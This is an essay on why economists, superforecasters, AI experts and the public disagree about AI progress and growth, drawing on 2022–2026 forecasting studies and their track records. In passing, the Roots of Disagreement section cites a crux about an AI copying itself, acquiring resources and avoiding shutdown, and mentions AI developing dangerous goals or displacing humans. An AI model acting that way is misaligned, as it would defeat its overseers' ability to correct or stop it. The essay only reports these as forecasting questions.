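Karger and colleagues tested whether this is true of experts generally. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked for forecasts of US growth and then for forecasts that assumed a particular level of AI by 2030. In the most advanced scenario, which resembles LEAP's "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The researchers stressed in the instructions that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

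| Median forecast of annual growth | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The groups disagreed more when they assumed the same AI progress. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 1.8 percentage points above the economists', compared with half a point when each group used its own expectations about AI. Yet no group's median was close to 20% or 30%. The economists were also very uncertain. The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the rapid scenario would be below 1.0% in the late 2040s and a 10% chance that it would be above 7.0%.

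The researchers then broke down the variance in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%. The researchers conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists mostly disagree about the effects of capable AI rather than about whether it will arrive.

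That 0.3% is small partly because the economists think rapid AI would change growth so little. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds little more than a tenth of a point to the overall forecast. For someone who thinks rapid AI would bring 20% growth, the same change in probability would add over two points. Disagreement about AI can therefore affect technologists' growth forecasts much more than economists'.

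The study probably missed the technologists with the most extreme views. It included only 27 people from AI companies, and 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The survey took eight hours on average, and many lab employees would not give up that much time for $100 an hour. Some insiders may also be imagining AI far more capable than the rapid scenario describes. If so, part of the apparent dispute about economics is still a dispute about AI. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have stuck too closely to the historical growth figures the survey showed them.

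Even so, one comparison supports the idea that beliefs about economic growth don't simply follow from beliefs about AI progress. In February 2026, LEAP's respondents gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this study's participants had, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

To technologists, this kind of result suggests that economists are ignoring obvious evidence. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points to the AI companies' fast-growing revenue and argues that anyone who expects that growth to slow dramatically has the burden of proof. Most economists would put the burden on anyone who expects economic growth to leave the range it has stayed in for generations. Each side treats a different trend as the default, a kind of disagreement that is hard to resolve with evidence about AI.

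### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to get people with different expectations to persuade each other in its XPT tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included AI researchers and specialists in other risks, such as graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. Participants saw one another's arguments and had incentives to explain their reasoning clearly. They could also earn rewards for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a reason to understand that group's best arguments.

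For one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster started at 5% and ended at 2.5%, while the median AI expert started and ended at 25%. The experts' median therefore went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

Participants with dozens of questions to answer may have had too little time for this one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore ran a much more intensive study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement. The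 question this time was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years.

The skeptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, participants could summarize the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

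The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change people's minds. They and the organizers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants who disagreed from 22.7 points to 21.5. Questions about AI's economic effects in the next few years, which people often argue about, made little difference.

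Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date by which the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group often started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones tend to die out.

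But some of the dispute was still about AI. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in *every* field and how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. Participants on both sides also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. They may have meant that respected colleagues would only change their minds for good reasons, but people who mainly follow their group would give the same answer.

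The organizers had chosen these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so they were harder to persuade than most. Adversarial collaborations in other fields also often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in one said beliefs had changed, 24% said beliefs had not changed, and 41% said it was complicated.

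### How shared evidence can widen a gap

People whose initial estimates are far apart can move further apart even if they interpret all the evidence the same way. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person gives a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that growth will exceed 15% in some year before 2100, and another gives it 25%, or 1 to 3. After both see evidence that is three times more likely if the claim is true, the first person's odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%, and the second's become 3 to 3, or 50%.

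| Pieces of evidence, each three times likelier if the claim is true | Starting at 5% | Starting at 25% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| 1 | 14% | 50% | 36 |
| 2 | 32% | 75% | 43 |
| 3 | 59% | 90% | 31 |
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 15 |

The two are learning at the same rate, even though the gap between them grew from 20 points to 43, and neither is being stubborn. After enough evidence they will nearly agree. The gap in the adversarial collaboration would be harder to close. A single piece of evidence of this strength would move the median skeptic only from 0.1% to 0.3%, and reaching 25% would take between five and six independent pieces.

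Asterisk's explanation is that neither side has evidence this strong. Weak arguments should not change people's minds much, so their forecasts will mostly reflect their starting assumptions.

Different starting assumptions cannot fully explain the XPT results, though. When the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, their odds roughly halved. If the AI experts had seen the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, their odds should have halved too, taking their median from 25% to about 14%. It stayed at 25%. Many individual forecasts could have moved in both directions without changing the median, but the groups appear to have disagreed about the strength of the arguments as well as the claim's initial likelihood.

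One reason, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, is that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. Small differences in trust at each step compound over a long argument. If an argument depends on five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is 33% likely. At 60% per step, it is 8% likely. Two people could therefore make very different forecasts even if neither would call any step false.

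### Should they have agreed in the end?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, people cannot agree to disagree, and their probabilities must be equal even if they have never told each other what evidence they have. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that they must be rational, revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule and have identical priors. Their current probabilities and their rationality must also be common knowledge, so that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

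Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 20%. Ann has private evidence that triples the odds, so she announces 43%. Ben knows her prior, so he can work out that her evidence tripled the odds. His own, independent evidence halves them. He combines the two and announces 27%. Ann can now work out that Ben's evidence halved the odds, so she moves to 27% as well.

If Ann had started at 5% and Ben at 25%, and each knew the other's prior, they could still have deduced each other's evidence. But after combining the evidence, Ann would be at 7% and Ben at 33%, and neither would have any more evidence to share.

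The participants in XPT knew a good deal about one another's forecasts and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's conditions failed. Different priors are the obvious explanation, and philosophers have long doubted that real people share priors. But a prior in Aumann's theorem is what someone believes before *any* evidence, while Asterisk attributes people's starting beliefs to "a lifetime of evidence", little of it about AI. If an economist says 5% because of what she has learned from decades of studying growth, a technologist can learn something about that evidence from her forecast, just as Ben learned about Ann's evidence from her 43%. Different experience can explain why the groups began so far apart, but not why they stayed there after hearing from each other, unless their priors also differed in Aumann's sense or they doubted each other's reasoning.

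Philosophers have debated what people should do in more ordinary cases, when they disagree with someone who is as well informed and as good at reasoning as they are. David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. He argues that if they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less confident in their answer, even the one who got it right. Adam Elga argues that people should give such a person's opinion as much weight as their own. Otherwise, they could decide that they were the better judge just from how often the other person disagreed with them.

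Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores how well each person handled the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10%. One person correctly says 10%, and the other misreads the evidence and says 50%. If they split the difference, both end up at 30%, and the first person gives up a correct estimate. Kelly thinks that person may stay closer to 10%. Christensen and Elga can reply that people who have misread the evidence usually feel just as sure as people who haven't.

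If the two groups in XPT had treated each other as peers and split the difference, both would have ended at about 15%. On Kelly's view, one group may have been right to hold firm, depending on which judged the arguments better. Nobody can check that until growth passes 15% or the century ends.

Elga allows an exception that seems to fit this dispute well. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither side regards the other as an equally good judge of the subject. Similarly, if you think long theoretical arguments are a poor guide to the future, you will have less trust in the judgment of anyone who relies on them. But this lets each side dismiss the other without independent evidence of which is more reliable. XPT's two groups have been about equally accurate on the questions scored so far, so neither has much reason to dismiss the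 other.

### Reasonable differences or a refusal to learn?

People can reasonably start from different assumptions because the same history supports different estimates of how likely rapid change is. Economic growth has sped up dramatically about twice in the last 10,000 years, first with farming and then with industry. Someone who counts by years would put the chance of another such change at about 1.5% in any 75-year period. But most of the research in history has happened in the last century. Someone who counts by the amount of research, because research produces growth, will think another acceleration much more likely. A new AI model can't show which way of counting is right.

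If the groups have different views of how the world changes, they should also disagree about subjects other than AI. XPT gives some evidence that they do. Rosenberg and colleagues note that its experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters to all the extinction risks, including nuclear war and biological threats. But the difference was much larger for AI, so a general tendency to make dramatic forecasts explains only part of the disagreement about AI.

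Different assumptions explain some of the gaps better than others. They fit the disputes about growth and extinction, where people who expect similar AI capabilities disagree about the consequences. They do less to explain why Anthropic's staff and the public disagree about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, since that question was only about what AI will be able to do. Perhaps many members of the public assume that the technology itself will change slowly. That would fit LEAP's finding that the public expected progress on long tasks to slow almost to a halt after 2026, but careless answers would produce much the same pattern.

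People who let no result count against their assumptions are refusing to learn. A technologist who expects explosive growth should lose some confidence each year that growth stays ordinary. Suppose he gives his theory a 50% chance, and thinks annual growth has a 60% chance of passing 5% by 2030 if the theory is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. If growth doesn't pass 5% by then, he should lower his confidence to about 30%. An economist who expects slow adoption should be equally willing to say how quickly firms would have to reorganize around AI to change her mind. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions, and argues that each already leads to testable predictions.

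The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration found theory unpersuasive, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. She thinks the crux has a 20% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 3.4% if it did and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Writing those numbers down in advance makes it easy to tell later whether she is still learning. If the event happens and her estimate is still 1%, she will have to explain why.

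## Whose forecasts have proved right

Since 2022, nearly every group of forecasters has underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, and those who expected the fastest progress have usually been the least wrong. This favors the insiders, but less strongly than the number of underestimates suggests, because insiders in earlier decades had a poor record and the forecasts that divide today's groups most sharply, about growth, jobs and catastrophe, can't be checked for years.

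### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters and experts in XPT made their forecasts in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What AI had achieved by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
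| Its score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts thought these results were about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, but even the experts gave each one less than a 50% chance.

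Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal, for a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. Experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Both scores are close to the worst possible score of 1, but the experts did better by 0.12. If no AI had won gold, both groups would have scored almost zero, and the superforecasters would have done better by 0.007.

One gold medal therefore outweighs about 17 similar questions on which nothing happens. 8.6% is a better forecast than 2.3% only if events like this happen more often than about once in 18 questions, and a single medal can't show whether they do.

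The other three questions also favor the experts. If all four were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. However, all four depended on how fast AI models improved over the same three years. If they count as one question, the evidence favors the experts by just under 3 to 1. That is a good reason to trust the experts somewhat more about AI, but someone who strongly favored the superforecasters beforehand could reasonably still do so.

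Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from their technology. If so, AI experts may have done well partly because theirs happened to advance quickly.

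Across the 38 questions resolved so far, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would rank around the 3rd percentile of participants. This is some of the best evidence that the public's forecasts deserve less weight than the other groups', although the questions cover nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices as well as AI.

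Individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were fairly easy to forecast with these rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still no better than extending the trend. Insiders who follow the trends closely may owe much of their success to extending them, which anyone could do.

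The tournament's organizers had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions, which covered the next three years, with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones.

### A year of forecasts from people with short timelines

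Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The publication AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, though usually no more than five years. Their outlook resembled that of the AI safety community. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

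| Measure | When they were asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
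| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The two figures in some rows come from before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Respondents were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, a little too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and too pessimistic about the other two, especially Cybench. Some had thought labs would avoid reporting high hacking scores because the scores might attract attention.

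The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The three companies' combined revenue was probably about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

These enthusiasts underestimated how much people would pay for AI. They also expected the public to think more about AI, and to become much more worried about technology, than it did.

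Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions about one company are a very small sample.

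Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those with longer timelines, and were slightly less accurate, though the difference could be chance. People can also agree about benchmarks but have very different timelines. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. A year of benchmark results can't show whether he is right.

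Ajeya Cotra, to whom many of Clarke's respondents deferred, finished third in the survey, so at least one of the people they defer to is good at short-range forecasting. But nobody gave the same questions to superforecasters or the public, and the questions covered one year rather than three, so the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast doesn't show that the survey's respondents would have beaten the superforecasters in XPT.

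### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He found that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

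Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, which he joined as a panelist in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average in every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (all groups) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
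| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work that AI assists with | 4% by the end of 2025 (most respondents) | 5.7% |

The most striking result is on FrontierMath, where AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

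The last row is less impressive than it looks. LEAP gave respondents a starting figure of 2%, but a later estimate put the starting level at about 4%. Someone who forecast 4% was therefore expecting use to double. If use rose from about 4% to 5.7%, it grew more slowly than they expected, and their forecast was too low only because the starting figure was too low.

Todd's explanation of his own errors probably applies to many other people. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also tended to expect benchmark scores to gain points steadily instead of doubling. After he corrected both mistakes, around the end of 2025, his forecasts improved.

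Todd has a stake in concluding that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype, and his review gives him a reply to them. He chose which forecasts to include, though he also lists his own misses. His forecast that the leading companies' annualized revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high.

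The timing of the review causes a bigger problem. If someone predicts that AI will score 75% by 2030, a score of 94% in 2026 proves the forecast too low. But if progress stalled at 50%, nobody could call the forecast too high until 2030. Anyone who checks forecasts before their deadlines will therefore find many that were too slow and hardly any that were too fast. LEAP's experts also made bold forecasts for 2030 about self-driving cars and the use of AI at work. Those could prove far too optimistic, but an October 2026 review couldn't count them as failures.

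XPT's Olympiad question had a similar bias, because it asked for the year in which an AI would first win gold, and only a win could settle it early. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem, since all its forecasts were for the end of the same year, and its respondents made errors in both directions. Its results are less dramatic, but that makes it a fairer guide to how accurately well-informed people forecast AI over a single year.

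### Mathematics

The largest surprise was in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

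The Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped prove in November 2026, is one of those problems. Todd thinks AI had already solved another in September. The researchers' median date was therefore off by about 28 years.

The two groups were probably about equally unprepared for what happened, even though a median of 2054 sounds much worse than 60% by 2040. If each respondent thought a solution was equally likely in every year until it came, the researchers' answer implies about a 4% chance of a solution by November 2026, and the LEAP experts' answer implies about 7%. Both figures would be lower if respondents thought the chance would grow as AI improved. An event with a 7% chance happens fairly often, so the LEAP forecast was not absurd, but it provided very little warning.

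The researchers in the 2024 survey had all published at leading AI conferences. Their mistake counts against the idea that insiders foresee progress because they understand the technology. Most academic researchers don't use the labs' unreleased models, but neither does Todd, who gave a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the chance is the same each year, the median LEAP expert's answer implies about 13% by that date. Todd expected faster progress on the benchmarks than most LEAP respondents did, but was apparently more skeptical about this question.

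He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having original ideas. Many people probably assumed the same. It was a reasonable guess about something nobody had measured, and extending a benchmark's trend would not have corrected the guess.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, came much closer. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, quotes him as saying that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year. Todd dates the prediction to July 2025 and notes that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Schmidt may have been a few months early, but those who dismissed his forecast were much further off.

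### AI 2027 and its pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story, so people can check much of it month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a later note that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. People who treat the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027 are therefore testing a stronger claim than its writers made.

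In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first nine months of the scenario with actual events and estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, 12 months of predicted progress would take about 18 months. By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%, and Todd gives the latest range as 70% to 90%.

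Some of the scenario's predictions were too slow. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Other predictions were too fast. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2025.

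Combining such different measures into one percentage requires a lot of judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% by averaging over individual predictions. They were grading their own work, so it is reassuring that they preferred the lower figures.

The forecasters graded themselves more generously on one mistake. The time-horizon graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress has been 66% as fast as the curve they published, but 104% as fast as a typical curve from the model they meant to use. The 66% is the better measure of their accuracy, because forecasters who grade themselves against what they meant to publish can always find an excuse. The intended model may still be useful for predicting future progress.

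Even a pace of 90% wouldn't show that the scenario's ending is right. Its 2025 section mostly extends trends that were visible when it came out. Its important claim is that AI will then enormously speed up its own development, and the events that would test that claim are set in 2027.

### Predictions that failed

People have been making confident but wrong predictions about AI for decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. If people had been learning from progress, later forecasters should have put AI fewer years away than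 earlier ones did.

The best-known failed forecast of the deep-learning era came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) quotes him saying in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

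Hinton forecast how well AI would read scans and used that forecast to give career advice. The Ledger grades him on the number of radiologists, which tests the advice but not the forecast. Even if a program had read scans better than any doctor by 2021, that number might not have fallen, because hospitals could have adopted the program slowly or ordered more scans. Medical students who followed his advice would then have made a mistake even though his forecast was right.

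By September 2026, five of the 11 forecasts in the Ledger had verdicts, and only one was a success. The forecasts it marks as failures include Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Some of these three misses are worse than others. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* thought Amodei was probably wrong but that the true figure might be pretty high, and the official at The Curve put it at 90% for one leading lab. Whether Altman was wrong depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning $500 million a year by September 2025. Musk's prediction was clearly wrong. He then said that digital superintelligence might come in 2025 and, if not,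 would come in 2026 "for sure". It hadn't arrived by early December.

Todd's rule of thumb is that when the companies' leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18. That error is small, but it would be large for longer forecasts if the same ratio held. In January 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would surpass almost everyone by 2026 or 2027. If that took up to three times as long, it could happen anytime from 2026 to about 2034. Todd's rule is therefore a reason to take the leaders seriously, but it doesn't show that their dates for AGI are right.

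Some of the leaders' statements are almost impossible to prove wrong. Amodei said only that AGI "could" arrive in 2026, so he won't have been wrong if it doesn't. According to Fortune (2025), many researchers regarded such talk as marketing.

The Ledger's one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky could have made the bet without thinking a gold medal was likely, as long as he thought it more likely than Christiano did. Both men belong to the safety community, so the result doesn't show whether insiders forecast better than outsiders.

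Lists of failed AI predictions contain mostly predictions that were too fast, and the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest ones. A forecast that machines will never do real mathematics has no deadline, so nobody can mark it wrong until a machine does it. Skeptics who do give dates can also be badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a podcast on which Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By mid-2026, several AI systems had probably matched them on the institute's benchmark, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

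Cowen seems to have been right, or very nearly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes another tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily have been chance. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier. Four of the ten still did better individually than every AI system.

AI experts haven't consistently predicted progress too early or too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an earlier survey of experts and finds that they predicted six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. Forecasters who later underestimated AI therefore couldn't have corrected their forecasts simply by looking at this record.

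### Jobs and growth

Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd likewise wrote in his 2025 article that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

Economists and others who expect slow adoption have been right so far, but this barely distinguishes them from the insiders. Most forecasts of dramatic economic effects, including those from Anthropic's staff, are for 2030 or later. Suppose an enthusiast had given a 10% chance to large effects by the end of 2026 and a skeptic had given 1%. The enthusiast would then have given a 90% chance to no large effects and the skeptic 99%, so their absence favors the skeptic only very slightly. It would count for much more against someone who had confidently predicted mass unemployment by 2026.

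AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than even enthusiasts expected, but it is still too small to have much effect on national statistics. Annualized revenue of $100 billion equals about a third of 1% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. AI could save customers far more than they pay for it, but the savings might not show up in GDP for years.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate that people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except perhaps on revenue. If he is right, both camps can claim a good record because each judges its forecasts by the measure it prefers.

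### How forecasters changed their minds

A forecaster who expects to predict an earlier date next month should predict it today. The direction of a careful forecaster's revisions should therefore be hard to predict, because the forecaster should already have accounted for any change that everyone could see coming.

Sarma and colleagues note that between two recent surveys of AI researchers, held a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. The date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier. So many revisions in the same direction suggest that people had been too slow to respond to the evidence, although the revisions aren't independent, because most people were responding to the same few years of fast progress.

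Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have both shortened and lengthened their forecasts. After *AI 2027* came out, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group now expected AI to do research on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. This doesn't fit the accusation that insiders only ever give each other shorter timelines.

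In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had revised their estimate of how quickly METR's time horizon was doubling, partly because of results from new models. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Other people can check the measurement behind the first change, but the second is mostly an insider's judgment about a model, and it lowers the capability he thinks is required without changing the estimated rate of progress.

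In August the group's forecasts became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose such an AI, even if the researchers were the best in the world. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

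The main reason was the METR study of Anthropic that Williams also cites. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR put the recent pace of improvement at about 1.9 times the old one, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Even the group's most aggressive forecast, made in August, had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

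The 4% shows how far off the model was, and in which direction. But the new forecast depends heavily on one report about one company. METR's range for the increase in speed was 1.5 to 2.8 times, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions widened it to 1.1 to 2.9. At the bottom of the wider range, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%. The 80% is explicitly a guess. METR thinks faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but it removed the evidence for this from the public version, so outsiders can't check it.

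Other forecasters made large revisions in the same month. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Two groups that reach similar conclusions within days of each other may both be responding well to new evidence, but they may also be reading the same report.

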